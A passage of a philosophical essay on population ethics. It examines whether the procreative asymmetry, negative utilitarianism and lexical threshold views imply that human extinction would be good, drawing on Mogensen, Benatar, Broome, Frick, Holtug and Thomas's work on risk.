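People regularly accept pain for the sake of later happiness, and anyone who accepts the momentary version has to explain why this isn't a mistake. Mogensen describes three possibilities for a person called Csaba, whose life would have two periods.

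| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | Ω | Ω |
| A mild buzz of pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Great joy, then mild suffering | 5 | −1 |

Benatar has said that a life with only good in it is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. On this view, the mild buzz is as good for Csaba as never existing, and the life with great joy is worse than never existing because it contains some suffering. The joyful life would then be worse for Csaba than the mild buzz, although he gains 4 units in one period and gives up only 2 in the other. The philosopher Campbell Brown also derives an implausible verdict from Benatar's remark.

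Benatar could reply that if Csaba is going to exist either way, missing out on joy would deprive him, so the joyful life can be better for him than the mild buzz. But this creates a circle, in which the joyful life is better than the buzz, the buzz is as good as never existing, and never existing is better than the joyful life. Benatar could accept the circle by saying that the comparison depends on whether Csaba's existence is settled, but he would then give up a single ranking of the three. For reasons like these, Mogensen and Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, both deny that Benatar's conclusion follows from his asymmetry, though Draper accepts that the asymmetry exists.

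Negative utilitarians can't appeal to deprivation, since they give joy no weight even for people who already exist. Their best reply is that most ordinary trades of discomfort for pleasure reduce suffering in the long run. Someone who never puts up with discomfort will probably end up bored, lonely or ill. Gloor likewise thinks that pleasure has great instrumental value, because it keeps cravings away. This explains much everyday behaviour, but not the person who walks through the cold for two hours of pleasure they will forget. Gloor replies that this person may have a considered goal of having more pleasure in their life, and that nothing is wrong with such a goal.

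But if people's goals can justify accepting their own pain, those goals should also matter when we decide whether to create those people. Most of the ten billion would presumably say that their 10 units of suffering were worth enduring, yet the momentary version still counts that suffering against creating them. Gloor's counterexample is deliberately creating a person who would prefer even infinite suffering to non-existence. That person would endorse their life, and creating them still seems wrong. So endorsement alone can't justify creating someone. But this is a strange case, and it gives little reason to overrule people who endorse lives that are good by any normal standard.

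### Can a pinprick condemn a blissful life?

On the momentary version, adding a person whose life is pure bliss apart from one pinprick makes the world worse. Benatar accepts that such a person would be harmed by coming into existence, and Yoshizawa explains that he thinks every actual life contains some pain. But Benatar adds that the harm may be so slight that other considerations, such as other people's interests, outweigh it. Parents who want a child could then be justified in having one whose life would be almost perfect.

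This answers the worry about a single life, but the pinpricks still add up. If a pinprick is 0.001 units of suffering, then 60,000 blissful lives with one pinprick each contribute −60, the same as one of the miserable lives in the example. On the momentary version, adding 70,000 of these blissful lives is therefore worse than adding one miserable life. Considering other people's interests doesn't help, because we can suppose that neither choice affects anyone else.

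Someone who finds this absurd could return to the whole-life version, on which the blissful lives contribute nothing. They could also keep judging moments but hold that only suffering above some level of severity cannot be outweighed. Pinpricks would fall below that level, so the bliss could outweigh them.

### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

A lexical view gives one kind of value absolute priority over another, as the first letter of a word takes priority in a dictionary. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, a name Andreas Mogensen takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, applies this to extreme suffering. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) defines it in terms of lifetime welfare. On this view, some level of lifetime welfare is so terrible that adding even one life at that level makes the outcome worse, no matter how many good lives we add with it or how good they are.

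This is a whole-life view, since a happy life with a few hours of agony in it may be nowhere near the threshold. A momentary version would apply the threshold to experiences, so that a few hours of sufficiently terrible agony could outweigh everything else in a life. Neither version requires the procreative asymmetry, so happy lives can still add value. If lives at −50 fall below the threshold, the ten-billion-life future is worse than having none of those people, but if only lives at −1,000 do, the happy lives can outweigh the bad ones.

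Mogensen doesn't endorse the view, but he shows that it follows from premises that many people would accept. He assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to the ranking. He then adds two more substantial premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives would be worse than any number of lives just barely not worth living. The second is that enough lives just barely not worth living can outweigh any group of good lives. The argument goes as follows:

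1. Suppose that a thousand tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were at least as good as, say, a million slightly bad ones, we could swap them one at a time, and a thousand tortured lives would be at least as good as a billion slightly bad ones. That contradicts the supposition, so even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
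2. Take any group of wonderful lives. Adding them together with enough slightly bad lives makes the outcome worse.
3. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. So adding the wonderful lives together with one tortured life makes the outcome worse too.

People who accept the whole-life asymmetry on the strict reading don't need this argument, because for them one slightly bad life already outweighs any number of happy ones. The argument matters more for people who value happy lives and have to decide which premise to give up.

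If they give up the first premise in the most natural way, they must accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. If they give up the second, they must think that some lives are good enough to outweigh any number of slightly bad ones. One theory that allows this measures welfare in two dimensions, deep goods (such as autonomy and meaning) and trivial goods, and gives priority to the deep ones. Mogensen suggests that chickens raised for meat might have lives only barely not worth living, in which case the best human lives could outweigh any number of them on this theory. Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations helps little, because the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be tiny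 compared with the number of people who may live in the future.

### Can one person's happiness repay another's suffering?

Some people think the threshold view is plausible without any argument, and cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in abject misery. Most citizens accept the arrangement, but some walk away, and many readers admire them. Mogensen doubts that this reaction reflects a belief that the happiness can't outweigh the misery. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit in wrongdoing. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and her misery doesn't contribute to the city's happiness, but rescuing her would destroy it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his own intuition survives a similar change to a related case.

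A more general argument is that only the person who suffered can be compensated for that suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* describes a view on which only problems, such as suffering, have real victims. Failing to create a good has no victim, on this view, if its absence troubles nobody, so we can't cancel a problem in one place by creating something unproblematic elsewhere.

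Which version the argument supports depends on what "elsewhere" includes. If it means only other people's lives, the argument supports the whole-life version, since someone who endures an operation can benefit from the years of health that follow. If it also means other times in the same life, the argument supports the momentary version, but its defenders have to explain away the pain that people willingly accept for their own later benefit. The argument is stronger when it concerns other people's lives, since the benefit then goes to someone who didn't suffer.

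Even when benefits and harms fall on different people, the benefits can outweigh the harms without compensating those harmed. Nothing that a railway's passengers enjoy can compensate a worker who died building it, yet many people think the railway was worth building. They believe that the world with the railway is better overall, not that the passengers' enjoyment cancels the death. Someone who denies that it is better needs a separate claim about how goods and bads combine across people, and the threshold view provides one for extreme suffering.

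### Where would the threshold be?

Any threshold faces a continuity problem. Imagine a scale of pain from 1, a mild ache, to 100, the worst torture. A thousand people suffering at 99 for a day seems worse than one person suffering at 100 for a day, and a million people suffering at 98 seems worse still. If every step like this makes things worse, then after 99 steps, 10²⁹⁷ people with a mild ache is worse than one person being tortured. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must reject one of the steps. With a threshold at 70, one person suffering at 70 would be worse than any number of people suffering at 69, although the sufferers could hardly tell the difference.

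One reply bases the threshold on consent. On this proposal, no happiness can outweigh suffering so bad that the person, at that moment, would not agree to continue it in return for anything in the future. This ties the threshold to a change that matters to the sufferer, and it explains why a pinprick falls well below it. But people differ in when they would reach that point, and in the middle of severe pain many would refuse a bargain that they had sensibly accepted beforehand and would be glad of a week later. A woman in labour might beg for the pain to stop, whatever she had to give up. The proposal would then imply that nothing could outweigh her pain, even if she disagreed for the rest of her life.

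Another reply is that the threshold is vague, like the line between being bald and not being bald. There is no exact number at which aches become torture, but there are clear cases on both sides. Defenders of this reply may have to say that some populations near the boundary are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Mogensen finds such gaps in the ranking plausible. He also describes an ordering from Jacob Nebel's work on two-dimensional welfare, in which a difference in deep goods takes absolute priority only when it exceeds a certain size. This avoids giving absolute priority to a barely noticeable difference. However, an outcome that is slightly ahead in deep goods but far behind in trivial ones is then neither better nor worse than its rival.

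But if we reject every threshold, we have to accept that enough mild aches would be worse than torture. Some philosophers would rather deny that "worse than" is transitive, which Mogensen says he can't take seriously. A defender of the threshold can reasonably say that an arbitrary line is easier to accept than either of these views. We don't need to know exactly where the line falls to compare torture with mild aches, but we do for long illness, severe depression and other suffering in between.

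## Does the asymmetry imply that human extinction would be good?

On the threshold view, one life of terrible torment is enough to make a future worse than extinction, however many wonderful lives come with it. Critics of the asymmetry think it implies that even one mildly miserable life would be enough.

Nils Holtug made this charge in 2004. He imagines the last few inhabitants of Earth choosing whether to carry on the human race or let it die out by having no children. Mogensen adds that they will be equally happy either way, so that only the welfare of their descendants is at stake. Holtug's argument then has four steps:

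1. If they have children, billions of people will eventually live, and a few of them will be miserable.
2. The miserable lives make the outcome worse.
3. The happy lives make it neither better nor worse.
4. So it would be better if none of these people ever lived.

This is how the earlier future of ten billion people at welfare 50 and ten million at −50 came to score −500 million.

Anyone who accepts the asymmetry accepts steps 2 and 3. Step 4 also needs the premise, which Holtug leaves unstated, that something bad together with something neutral is always bad overall. Johann Frick calls this the decomposition principle. Arithmetic supports it only if "neutral" means zero, since a negative number plus zero is negative.

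### Why neutral can't mean equally good

In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), the philosopher John Broome finds it very natural to think that adding a happy person is neutral, but argues that this idea fails under scrutiny. His proof begins by supposing that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without them. Mogensen gives a numerical version of the proof.

| | Existing person | Added person |
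|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | Ω |
| Person added at 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person added at 6 | 5 | 6 |

On this supposition, adding the person at 5 and adding the same person at 6 are each exactly as good as adding nobody. If two things are each exactly as good as a third, they are exactly as good as each other, so adding the person at 5 would be exactly as good as adding them at 6. That can't be right, because the extra unit is better for them and worse for nobody. The same proof works with 600 in place of 6.

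This is a problem for the strict reading, which implies that a future in which ten billion new people live at welfare level 50 is no better than one in which the same people live at level 1. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, calls Melinda Roberts's attempt to defend the equality interpretation ingenious, but he prefers to understand neutrality differently.

### Neutrality as incomparability

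Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equally good. Broome's example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needs him and escaping to Britain to fight for his country. A small advantage, such as a slightly more comfortable boat, doesn't seem to settle the choice, though it would if the two options were equally good.

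If adding a happy person is like this, then adding someone at either 5 or 6 is neither better nor worse than adding nobody, but adding them at 6 is still better than adding them at 5. The table then no longer leads to a contradiction, because "neither better nor worse" doesn't carry over from one pair to the next as "equally good" does.

Broome calls such options incommensurate. Frick notes that this could mean either that the options can't be compared at all or that they stand in some fourth relation, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. He thinks parity makes the better case. In *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) counts two outcomes as incommensurate when different preferences between them are permissible. This fits the couple who may reasonably either want a happy child or not want one.

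### How a neutral thing can cancel a bad one

Incomparability solves the problem of equality but has a drawback. In the next table, the existing person is worse off if a happy person is added.

| | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | Ω |
| Person added at 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 |

Equal shares look better than adding the person at 1, since the total rises from 6 to 8 and the inequality disappears. Neutrality means that adding the person at 1 is not worse than adding nobody. So equal shares are not worse than adding nobody either. If they were, adding the person at 1 would be worse still, which contradicts neutrality.

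But in a direct comparison of the first row with the last, the existing person loses a unit, which is bad, and a happy person comes into existence, which is neutral, yet the combination is not worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can neutralise bad things. Anyone who accepts both the asymmetry and the modest judgement about equal shares must give up the decomposition principle, which Holtug's argument depends on.

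Giving it up fits how incomparability works in other cases. Suppose you have two job offers, teaching in Leeds and nursing in Lisbon, and neither is better. The hospital then lowers its offer by £50 a year. The pay cut is bad and swapping Leeds for Lisbon is neutral, yet the Lisbon job still doesn't seem worse than the Leeds job. If £50 were enough to make it worse, the two offers must have been almost exactly equal before, and they weren't. A large enough loss can make one option worse than the other, though, as a cut of £20,000 might well do here.

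Broome draws the opposite conclusion and gives up the neutrality intuition as a claim about value. He thinks greedy neutrality isn't what anyone meant by neutrality, and that it could cancel even the badness of mass deaths from climate change. He allows that the intuition may still hold as a claim about our responsibilities. Rabinowicz replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. His reply is easy to accept when neutrality cancels a small loss to people who don't yet exist, but much harder when the loss falls on people alive now.

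### Mixed futures need not be worse

So far the table has shown only that Holtug's argument rests on a premise his opponents have reason to reject. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen uses a table adapted from work by Tomi Francis to argue directly that adding a mix of happy and miserable people need not make things worse.

| | Existing person | First added person | Second added person |
|---|---|---|---|
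| Nobody added | 5 | Ω | Ω |
| Both added at 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One miserable, one happy | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last row seems better than the middle row, because one person loses 2 units, the other gains 4, and the existing person isn't affected. Adding both people at 1 is neutral, so adding nobody is not better than the middle row. Then adding nobody can't be better than the last row, even though the only difference is that the last row adds one miserable life and one happy life.

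The same comparison works for billions of people. Suppose the 10.01 billion people in the mixed future all lived at 1 instead, so that adding them would be neutral. Moving from there to the mixed future gives ten billion people 49 more units each and takes 51 units from each of the other ten million. The total gain is 490 billion units and the total loss is about half a billion. If that is an improvement, the mixed future is not worse than extinction, despite its ten million miserable people.

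Suppose that a future contains both happy and miserable lives, and that we may add up gains and losses among the same people. If the total welfare of the newcomers is above zero, this future is better than one in which all of them live very slightly above zero. Adding people with lives slightly above zero is neutral, so the mixed future can't be worse than adding nobody. If the total is below zero, the mixed future is worse than one in which all of them live very slightly below zero, which is itself worse than adding nobody. So on these assumptions, extinction is better only when the future contains more misery than happiness.

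This condition is much more demanding than Holtug's. A few unhappy people among billions are not enough to meet it. It is easier to meet if misery gets extra weight, but in the example happiness exceeds misery a thousand to one, so a unit of misery would have to outweigh a thousand units of happiness.

The argument works only if gains to some people can outweigh another person's misery. Defenders of the threshold view deny this when the misery is extreme enough, as does anyone who thinks that only benefits to the sufferer can compensate for misery. On these views, the last row of the table is worse than the middle row, so the argument fails. Mogensen's reply to Holtug is therefore strongest against critics who accept ordinary trade-offs between people but doubt that the asymmetry is compatible with them.

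### The same gap in Benatar's argument

Benatar's case against having children has the same hidden step. As Mogensen points out, it applies the decomposition principle within one life.

Csaba's case shows why Benatar can't rely on it, if we agree that the joyful life is better than the mild buzz. Benatar says that we should be indifferent between the buzz and never existing. If he means that the two are equally good, the joyful life must be better than never existing, which contradicts his position. If he means that they are incomparable, the joyful life is still not worse than never existing, so his conclusion fails.

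He can avoid this objection by denying that the joyful life is better than the mild buzz. Tranquilists do deny this, because only the mild buzz is free of craving. But they must then reject a trade that most people would make for themselves.

### Why survival is hard to call better

Greediness protects the asymmetry from Holtug, but it also weakens the case for survival, because happy additions can swallow good things too.

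| | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 5 | Ω |
| Existing person gains, another is added at 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Both at 5 | 5 | 5 |

Having both people at 5 is better than the middle row, by the same reasoning about equal shares. But it differs from adding nobody only by one happy life, so it can't be better than adding nobody. The middle row is worse than having both at 5, so it can't be better than adding nobody either, even though the existing person gains a unit and someone else has a life worth living.

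Making the gain larger doesn't help. Suppose the existing person rises by 100 units, to 105, while the newcomer lives at 1, for a total of 106. If the existing person had stayed at 5 and the newcomer had lived at 102, the total would be 107 and the gap between them smaller, so that outcome seems better. But it only adds a happy person to the original world, which is no improvement under the asymmetry, so the outcome with the 100-unit gain is no improvement either. If gains and losses add up in this way, adding happy people can stop a loss to others from making the outcome worse only when the loss is no larger than the happiness they bring, but it can stop a gain of any size from making the outcome better.

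One could avoid this conclusion by saying that some lives are so good that adding them improves the world. Broome mentions this possibility, and Frick considers a related one, that the existence of Kafka or van Gogh made the world better because of what they achieved, whatever their own welfare. Accepting either claim means giving up part of the asymmetry. A defender could also give people who already exist priority over people we might add, so that a large gain to existing people still counts when we add new ones. How we rank the same two worlds would then depend on who exists when we rank them.

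The obvious way to accept the asymmetry and still want humanity to survive is to find another reason why survival is good. Frick proposes that humanity itself has value, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. Mogensen grants that the asymmetry leaves room for such values, but warns that the neutrality of all the added lives could cancel them out, even if every future life were well worth living. He makes this point in his 2023 paper, abridged as *Would a world without us be worse?* in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

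Rejecting neutrality doesn't automatically restore the case for survival. Broome thinks there must be a single level of welfare above which a life is good to add and below which it is bad, with lives at that level neutral, but he doesn't know where the level is. Frick reports that Broome is therefore agnostic about whether losing all future lives to extinction would be good or bad, though he leans towards bad. Broome does think we can know that the loss would matter a great deal either way.

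### Can value depend on the options?

Frick has since tried to keep the asymmetry without greedy neutrality. On his 2022 view, which of two outcomes is better can depend on what else is available. He ranks the three outcomes in the equal-shares table as follows.

| Options available | Frick's ranking |
|---|---|
| Nobody added, or equal shares | Adding nobody is better |
| Person added at 1, or equal shares | Equal shares are better |
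| Nobody added, or person added at 1 | Adding the person is not worse |
| All three | Adding the person at 1 is worse than adding nobody |

Bringing someone into existence at 1 is unjust to them only when equal shares are possible, and Frick thinks that injustice makes the outcome worse. The ranking of outcomes therefore depends on which options are available, so we can't chain the comparisons together to show that equal shares are as acceptable as adding nobody. Frick can say that adding nobody is better, because the one person who would then exist would be better off than anyone would be under equal shares.

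Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. If drought or good weather determines which of the three happens, there are no options and no injustice, so the chain of comparisons holds again and equal shares are not worse than adding nobody. It would be strange if the same outcome became worse when someone could choose it. Frick's reason for preferring to add nobody, that everyone would be worse off under equal shares, is equally true when the weather determines the outcome.

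The objection is particularly awkward for extinction, since an asteroid might cause it. But even if Frick can answer the objection, his revision would make it harder to defend the asymmetry. Mogensen's answer to Holtug depends on a third outcome, in which everyone lives at 1. If rankings depend on the available options, a generation choosing only between a mixed future and no future can't appeal to that outcome. The mixed future might still be no worse than extinction, but Frick would need another argument to show that.

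### The world-exploder

Incomparability can't help negative utilitarianism avoid the conclusion that extinction would be good, because on that view happiness never offsets suffering. In 1958, R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. Using it would cause no suffering, whereas everyone who lives on will suffer at some point, if only from toothache. The theory therefore ranks everyone dying painlessly above humanity continuing, and if we must always bring about the best outcome, whoever has the weapon should use it. Smart calls this person a "world-exploder".

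The philosopher Simon Knutsson replied in 2019 that the argument overlooks other animals. As Mogensen explains, killing every human being would minimise human suffering, but it wouldn't obviously minimise total suffering. Negative utilitarianism favours the painless end of every being that can suffer. Smart comes close to saying this when he remarks that the world-exploder would be saving the animals too.

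Without that addition, whether human extinction would be good according to the theory depends on facts about animals. Farms in the United States produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007 alone, and their suffering would stop if we died out. But human activity has been reducing the number of wild animals. Studies that Mogensen cites put the average decline over forty years at 28% for species of land vertebrates and 22% for marine vertebrates. Many wild animals die young of hunger, disease or predation, so a world without humans could contain more suffering. Nobody knows which effect is larger, or how people will treat animals in a thousand years.

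How humans go extinct also matters. An engineered pandemic would probably spare species distantly related to humans, because pathogens cross to them less easily. An asteroid would kill vast numbers of wild animals. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Mogensen made the same point about an AI system that converted the whole planet into factories.

Knutsson's other reply is that rival theories have similar trouble. If the weapon also replaced everyone with a larger number of happier beings, the total view would rank the replacement above our survival, and a utilitarian who held that view would have to fire. So the fact that negative utilitarianism can recommend killing everyone is no reason to prefer the total view. This seems right, though both recommendations remain hard to believe. The trouble seems to lie partly in the demand that we always bring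 about the best outcome. Someone who rejects that demand can hold that an empty world would be better but that killing people to get one would be wrong. Knutsson himself thinks that people may argue for an end to procreation, but he rules out violence.

### What extinction takes from people now alive

In Holtug's story, nobody dies early and the last generation is perfectly content, but most of the ways humanity might actually end are nothing like this. A war or pandemic that killed everyone would cut short about eight billion lives, and the asymmetry gives no reason to discount those losses, because it concerns people we might create. Broome measures the harm of dying now by how much better your life as a whole would be if you went on living. If death made each person's life 25 units worse on average, the total loss would be 200 billion units.

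Even extinction through people ceasing to have children would harm the living, since many people want children and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. Negative utilitarians count pain, terror and grief, though not the happiness that the dead would have enjoyed. Extinction is therefore bad in some ways on every version of the asymmetry, although greedy neutrality may prevent this badness from making survival better overall.

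### The verdict for each version

On the strict reading, as Holtug says, childless extinction would be better than survival if even one future person would be miserable. Extinction by catastrophe is harder to judge, because the living would lose 200 billion units, far more than the 500 million units of misery in the future with ten billion people. But a billion years on Earth could bring 10¹⁷ lives. If one in a thousand of those people lived at −50, their misery would total 5 × 10¹⁵ units, 25,000 times the loss to the living, and the strict reading would favour even a catastrophe. That is a strong reason to reject it, and Broome's proof is another, which doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about extinction.

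On the offsetting reading, neither extinction nor survival is better, provided that happiness outweighs misery in the future as a whole. If most future lives were miserable, both this reading and the total view would imply that their absence would be an improvement.

The momentary version gives a harsher answer if happy moments count for exactly zero. Every future life would contain some suffering, so a painless end to all sentient life would be better, even if no future life were miserable. Whether human extinction alone would be better depends on what happened to other animals. If happy moments are instead incomparable with their absence, they can neutralise the suffering in a good life, and the answer is the same as on the offsetting reading.

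On lexical threshold views, any future that adds a life below the threshold is bad, and over a long enough time such a life seems likely. Mogensen mentions the philosopher Roger Crisp as sympathetic to this sort of argument for extinction. A defender could avoid the conclusion by setting the threshold at a depth of suffering that no one will ever reach, but this would look arbitrary without some independent reason. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the threshold is only one part of a theory of value, which other parts can supplement, and that extinction through voluntary childlessness may not be bad anyway. Mogensen still suspects that extinction would be very bad, though these arguments make him somewhat less sure.

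The asymmetry about what we ought to do doesn't rank a world with people against one without them. Under it, Holtug's last generation must not create miserable people but may choose whether to create happy ones. But they can't know which of their descendants will be miserable, so whether they may have children at all depends on how large a risk of creating a miserable life they may take.

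## How should the risk of creating miserable lives be weighed?

The asymmetry alone doesn't tell Holtug's last generation what to do, because they would be uncertain whether any child they might have would have a good or bad life. Thomas states the asymmetry only for lives that would certainly be bad or certainly be good, and no actual parent has that certainty. We need a further rule about risk, and several natural candidates have absurd implications.

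One candidate rule is to minimise expected harm, which is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose we can create Eve, whose welfare will be 100 if a coin lands heads or tails and −1 if it lands on its edge. Creating her involves a tiny expected harm and not creating her involves none, so the rule forbids creating her. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule would forbid nearly all procreation.

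Another candidate is to compare each person's expected welfare, counting non-existence as zero. But then Eve loses 10 if we decline to create her with a welfare of 10, which leads back to the total view. We could ignore the losses of people who are certain never to exist, but that makes too much depend on certainty. Suppose Adam and Eve can both live at 10, or Adam can live at 15 while Eve exists only if the coin lands on its edge. Eve's expected welfare in the second option is almost zero, so her loss of nearly 10 outweighs Adam's gain of 5. If she were certain never to exist, we would ignore her loss and could choose Adam's gain.

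If we instead compare only how well off Eve would be if she existed, we ignore how likely she is to exist. Suppose she can live at −10 for certain, or at −11 only if the coin lands on its edge. This rule favours making her miserable for certain, because −10 is better than −11.

Thomas suggests starting from a more sensible principle. We ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation, and we may create people whose lives would be good in expectation but don't have to. This principle permits Eve's coin toss, but it is hard to fit into a theory that also covers choices between several options and choices that affect people who exist anyway.

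### Choices that run in a circle

The standard theory of choice under risk is expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, multiplies the numbers by their probabilities, and recommends the option with the highest sum. A ranking by number can't be circular, because if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. But the asymmetry can lead to a circular ranking, as Thomas shows with the following options.

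| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 | Ω | Ω |
| Option 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Option 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

If the only options are 1 and 2, we ought to choose option 2, which benefits Adam and adds two happy people. Between options 2 and 3, we ought to choose option 3, since the same people exist in both and their total welfare rises from 315 to 345. Between options 3 and 1, many people drawn to the asymmetry would choose option 1, because it is better for Adam and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain. Some would make only the weaker claim that option 1 is permissible. But no set of numbers assigned to the options fits even that claim alongside the first two judgments, since numbers that put option 2 above option 1 and option 3 above option 2 would make option 3 required over option 1.

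Elections can produce the same pattern, known as Condorcet's paradox. *Sources of transitivity* introduces it with three people, Alan, Betty and Chico, who want snacks. Suppose Alan ranks apples above bananas above cherries, Betty ranks bananas above cherries above apples, and Chico ranks cherries above apples above bananas. Then two of the three prefer apples to bananas, two prefer bananas to cherries, and two prefer cherries to apples.

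Voting theorists have developed ways to pick a winner anyway, and Thomas adopts one of them, Markus Schulze's "beatpath" method. Where the method uses the size of each majority in an election, Thomas uses the strength of our reasons to choose one option over another. In the example, the reason to move from option 1 to option 2 has strength 5 (Adam's gain), the reason to move from 2 to 3 has strength 30, and the reason to move from 3 to 1 has strength 5.

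We then look for chains of such moves, each as strong as its weakest move. We rule out an option if the strongest chain from it to some other option is stronger than any chain back. A direct move of strength 30 leads from option 2 to option 3, while the only chain back goes through option 1 and has strength 5, so we rule out option 2. The strongest chains between options 1 and 3 have strength 5 in both directions, so both options are permissible. We may choose not to create Eve and Cain, but if we do create them, we shouldn't choose the option that is worse for them overall.

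The method also guarantees that if we ought to choose one option over each of the others in a two-way choice, we ought to choose it when all are available. Minimising total harm doesn't guarantee this. In a case from the philosopher Jacob Ross, Adam can live alone with a wellbeing of 10, Adam and Eve can both live at 20, or Adam can live at −200 while Eve lives at 100. We would choose the middle option over either of the others. But if harm means how much better off people could have been, the middle option contains 80 units of harm, since Eve could have had 100, while leaving Adam alone contains only 10, since he could have had 20. Minimising harm therefore requires leaving Adam alone. Thornley finds an especially acute version of this problem in two recent theories based on complaints.

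### Three cases without risk

Before weighing risk, we have to decide what the asymmetry implies when outcomes are certain. Thomas discusses three kinds of case in which Adam stands for the current generation and everyone else is a possible future person. The numbers in the last row are illustrative.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed addition | Adam 10 | Adam 10, Eve 10, Cain 10, Abel −1 |
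| Costly addition | Adam 10 | Adam 9, Eve 9, Cain 9 |
| Replacement | Adam 9.5; Eve, Cain and Abel at 1 | Adam 9; three different people at 10 |

Like the strict reading, a theory that only minimises complaints forbids adding the three people in mixed addition because of Abel. To avoid this, Thomas borrows philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require us to create the group, but it can justify doing so despite Abel's slightly bad life. This restates the offsetting reading as a claim about what we may do.

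Costly addition raises the question of whether happy newcomers can also justify a loss to someone who exists anyway. On a hard view they can't, so we ought to keep Adam at 10, while on a soft view either option is permissible. Melinda Roberts supports the hard view with a choice between feeding a starving child and creating an extra happy child, where surely we ought to feed the starving child. Thomas isn't sure this settles the matter, because our reaction may come from the power we have over the child in front of us.

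An argument from consistency supports the soft view. If Eve's happiness can justify creating Abel with a bad life, it is puzzling that her happiness can't justify Adam's loss of one unit. Thomas left the question open in his working paper, but in the version published in 2022 he presents new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm. The Global Priorities Institute, where he wrote the paper, notes that only the working paper includes the material on hard views.

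In the replacement case, Eve, Cain and Abel have good lives that couldn't have gone better for them, so nobody but Adam has a complaint about either option. A narrow view therefore favours option 1. On a wide view, we ought to choose option 2, just as we ought to if it made the same three people much better off. McMahan's case of the woman who should wait six weeks before conceiving supports the wide view. But Thomas considers a possible counterexample in which Eve is a horse. It doesn't seem wrong to breed a horse with a fairly good life when we could have created a human with a better one.

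This choice matters a great deal for longtermism, because most of what we do eventually changes who is born. But the two views agree when the lives being replaced are bad. If Eve, Cain and Abel would have lives at −1, their complaints against option 1 would outweigh Adam's loss of half a unit.

### From certain outcomes to risky ones

Thomas connects these verdicts to risky choices with three principles. Each requires us to treat two choices alike when they differ only in some way that shouldn't matter.

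1. Personwise supervenience covers choices that look the same from each person's point of view. If every person has the same probability of each pair of results, such as 10 under one option and 5 under the other, the verdict is the same. It doesn't matter whether one person's good luck coincides with another's.
2. Statewise supervenience covers choices that look the same in each state of the world, such as a coin landing heads. If the same number of people face each pair of results in every state, the verdict is the same. It doesn't matter which people they are.
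3. Scale invariance covers choices that differ only in size. If we replace each person with, say, ten people who have identical prospects, the verdict is the same.

We have to compare what someone gets under one option with what they would have got under the other, and one of those results can be non-existence.

Mixed addition shows how the principles work together. Leave out Adam, who isn't affected, and suppose that we can create Eve at 10, Cain at 10 and Abel at −1, or create nobody. We can turn this into a gamble about one person in three steps:

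1. Let a die decide which of the three gets the bad life, with two of its six faces for each person. However it lands, two people still live at 10 and one at −1, so by statewise supervenience the verdict doesn't change.
2. Each person now has a one in three chance of the bad life. Rearrange the results so that all three get −1 if the die shows 1 or 2, and all three get 10 otherwise. Each person's chances are the same as before, so by personwise supervenience the verdict doesn't change.
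3. The three people now have identical prospects, so by scale invariance we can replace them with one person.

Adding the group is therefore equivalent to creating one person with a two in three chance of living at 10 and a one in three chance of living at −1. We can't permit one and forbid the other unless we reject a principle.

Thomas's theorem generalises this. If the three principles hold, a theory's verdicts in cases without risk completely determine its verdicts in risky ones. So do its verdicts about gambles involving a single person. The proof assumes finitely many possible outcomes, with probabilities that are fractions. A commenter on *New GPI paper*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, compares this to choosing behind a veil of ignorance, as though you might turn out to be any of the people affected.

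The theorem doesn't depend on the asymmetry. If we maximise total welfare when there is no risk, we must maximise expected total welfare when there is. If we maximise average welfare when there is no risk, we must maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as the expected average. Suppose there is an even chance of one person at welfare 10 or nine people at welfare 0. The expected average is 5, but the expected total and the expected number of people are both 5, so the ratio is 1. The principles can therefore require us to depart from expected utility theory.

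If we minimise total harm when there is no risk, we have to minimise expected harm when there is. So we have to either accept both the strict reading and the rule against Eve's coin toss or reject both. Anyone who thinks her parents are permitted to take that gamble has a reason to accept the offsetting reading for groups.

### The wide, hard view as a sum

Thomas describes the wide, hard view as probably the most popular type. He also allows mixed additions on it, provided that they cost existing people nothing. To compare two options, call the one with at least as many people A and the other B. The strength of the reason to choose A over B is the sum of three terms:

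R = (N(A) − N(B)) + (M(A) − M(B)) + min(0, X)

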